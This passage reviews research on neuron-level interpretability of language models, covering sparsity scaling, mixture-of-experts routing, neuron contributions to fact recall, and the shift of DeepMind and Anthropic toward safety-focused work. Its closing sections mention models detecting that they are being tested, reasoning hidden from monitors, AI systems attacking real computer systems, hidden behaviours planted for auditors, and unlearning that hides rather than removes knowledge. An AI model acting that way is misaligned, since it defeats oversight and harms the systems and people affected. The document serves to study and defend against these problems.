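Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so their result couldn't show what happens as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on LessWrong in late November, the group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the ablation on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and looked for the smallest share of neurons that each model could keep on each token.

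In all four families of dense models (here, models without experts), the share fell as the models grew. The smallest Gemma 3 model, from Google, needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. But the number of neurons went up:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Approximate rise per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 4.5× |
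| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 3.7× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.8× |

The last column adjusts for the different size ranges, using only the smallest and largest model in each family. In every family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the number of parameters, but the difference in growth rate varied widely.

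The share of neurons a model needs falls while the number rises, because the total grows so fast. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the share it needs is 0.57 times as large, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons (36 × 0.57). The share would have had to fall below 1.1% for the number to stay at 14,000. Schoots and colleagues saw the same pattern when they pruned digit classifiers.

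Both figures are useful. Larger models are cleaner by the share, which indicates how selective their neurons are, but harder to interpret by the number, which indicates how much a researcher would have to read to account for one prediction. Goodfire's title is about the share and inneratom-ai's is about the number, so they contradict each other much less than they seem to.

### What an equal rise in loss leaves out

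The 2.9% limit allows each model the same relative increase in loss, but their performance still differs. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one has a loss of 2, the small model's loss may rise by 0.087, to 3.087, while the large model's may rise by only 0.058, to 2.058. The large model must therefore remain far better than the small one ever was, and some of its additional neurons presumably account for that better performance.

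A test of excess capacity would hold performance fixed instead. In the Gemma 3 family, a researcher could ablate neurons in the 27-billion-parameter model until its loss rose to that of the 270-million-parameter model, then compare the number of neurons left in each. If the large model needed about 14,000 neurons or fewer, the other 272,000 would be improving its predictions. If it needed many more, it would be using more neurons for the same performance, and its size would be making its predictions harder to explain. The published comparison can't distinguish between these cases.

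The average loss also doesn't show which predictions get worse. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict, so a model could lose a rare skill completely without its average loss rising much. The method also ranks neurons by how strongly they are active, but a strongly active neuron can matter little if its output weights are small. A better ranking might preserve the loss with fewer neurons. Later layers may also compensate for some of the ablated neurons, as in other cases of self-repair.

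A count of 286,000 neurons is the largest number of explanations a researcher might need for one token. The true number could be much smaller, because some neurons may do the same thing. If 40 of the neurons kept on a token respond to the same feature, a researcher can describe them together, as with the frequency groups in modular addition. But if each makes a finer distinction, as in Cammarata's image networks, each needs its own description.

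### How much the router helps

Mixture-of-experts models complicate the comparison because each expert processes only the tokens the router sends it. Suppose a neuron would respond to both numbers and surnames, but its expert receives only numbers. Its recorded activity will suggest that it detects only numbers.

inneratom-ai checked how much of the apparent cleanness comes from this sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, they set the router's groups aside and sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts similar items together. Measured within these groups, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did under the router. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from dividing the tokens into groups of similar ones, and a simple algorithm can do that nearly as well.

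The sorting is still part of how the model works. If a neuron never receives surnames, a researcher doesn't need to know how it would respond to them. Part of the explanation moves to the router, which the researcher also has to understand. The finding matters more for comparisons between models, because a mixture-of-experts model's neurons shouldn't be called cleaner than a dense model's if the difference lies in which tokens they receive. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

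Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which runs on every token, out of their ablation. When inneratom-ai re-measured the model's sparsity with that expert's neurons included, the share of neurons kept under the original rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together brought it down to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original 7.8% suggests.

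inneratom-ai's study doesn't test whether the neurons have readable descriptions. The group plans to check Cammarata's 90% estimate in a separate labelling study.

### Facts in many neurons, most of them readable

In a November 2026 study for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled it through several paths that a person could follow. This redundancy would have misled a researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time, but it didn't make them hard to interpret.

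Unlike earlier work, their method considers what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its activation. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. An earlier automated description, based only on what activated the neuron, didn't mention the name.

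In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron that contributed one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would still pass the test. They also found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning when it is moved to another layer, so a researcher doesn't have to work out a new set of meanings for each layer.

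These results fit *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that describing a circuit takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. They also fit Linsefors's expectation that well-trained models won't have superposition in their MLP neurons. Together, they weaken the case for assuming that large models must be disentangled before anyone can interpret them. But they don't compare models of different sizes, so they can't show whether facts become more widely spread as models grow.

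### Reading a model with millions of parts

Even if every neuron in a large model could be described clearly, describing them all would take a long time. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. At one minute per pole, a person would need about 22 years of full-time work. Frontier models are much larger, and sparse training would be too expensive for them.

Agents like those that Tigges and colleagues used could do most of this work, so having more parts increasingly adds to computing costs more than to researchers' time. The parts that nobody can explain are a more lasting problem. Suppose that 3% of neurons remain unexplained at every size, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B. The smallest Gemma 3 model would then use about 400 unexplained neurons on each token, and the largest would use about 8,600. A developer who wants to rule out hidden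 behaviour has to worry about that growing number, even if the share stays constant.

Describing an algorithm requires explaining how the neurons combine, as in modular addition, so describing every neuron individually would not be enough. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. The Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead because the technical and practical barriers to deep, reliable understanding were too great.

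The DeepMind team now wants each project to have a measurable task that shows whether the method is useful, and recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning. In a talk on this change, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell that it is being tested, in which adding a fixed direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. One commenter on the announcement objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have supplied one.

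Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems, and developers need to find out why.

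Investigations like these need only the parts of a model that bear on one incident. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for such work. Individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models, and helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
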